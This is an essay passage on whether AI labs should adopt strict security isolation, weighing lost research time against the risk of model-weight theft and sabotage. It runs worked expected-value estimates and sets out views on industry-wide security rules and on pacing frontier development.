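Opponents of strict isolation fear that it would slow a lab down and let a less careful competitor or an authoritarian state take the lead. Supporters answer that a lead is worth little if someone can steal the model weights. Both arguments depend on how much isolation slows research and how likely theft is without it.

Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and isolation would delay it by six weeks but reduce the chance of theft to 5%. Suppose also that a theft would wipe out the lead. With isolation, the lab's expected lead is about 7.1 months (95% of 7.5). Without it, the expected lead is nine months multiplied by the chance that nobody steals the model. Isolation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of theft without it is above about 21%. If the delay were four months instead of six weeks, that chance would have to be above 47%.

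Anthropic's current delay is six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The delay therefore gives up a much larger share of a company's lead at home than of its lead over China, though companies usually cite competition with China as the reason they can't slow down.

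The calculation is probably too favourable to isolation, because stolen weights wouldn't erase the whole lead. The rival would still lack the lab's methods, staff and perhaps its computing power. And if a second American lab is poorly guarded and only three months behind the first, the rival can steal that lab's model instead. The first lab's isolation then protects only its three-month lead over the second, and uses up half of that lead. This is the best argument for Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's position that strict security makes most sense as an industry-wide rule.

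It is a weaker argument for doing nothing until such a rule exists. A lab that made no preparations would need years to comply, because of the chips and buildings required. Williams and Freund add that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. In March, they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning called for. Amodei has since gone further. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, and in November he proposed legislation to control the pace. He still opposes a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

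In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and thinks the company pushes others to race by racing at the front itself.

Thiergart's case for isolation applies even without a lead over other countries. She argues that if two countries were level, each would have more reason to sabotage the other's models. Once AI is doing most AI research, she adds, a lab that lost a few weeks to sabotage might never catch up. Other states with strong hacking abilities would also remain a threat. An enclave that keeps unapproved code away from the weights protects them from tampering as well as theft, so a lab could still need one even if rivals had no reason to steal its weights.
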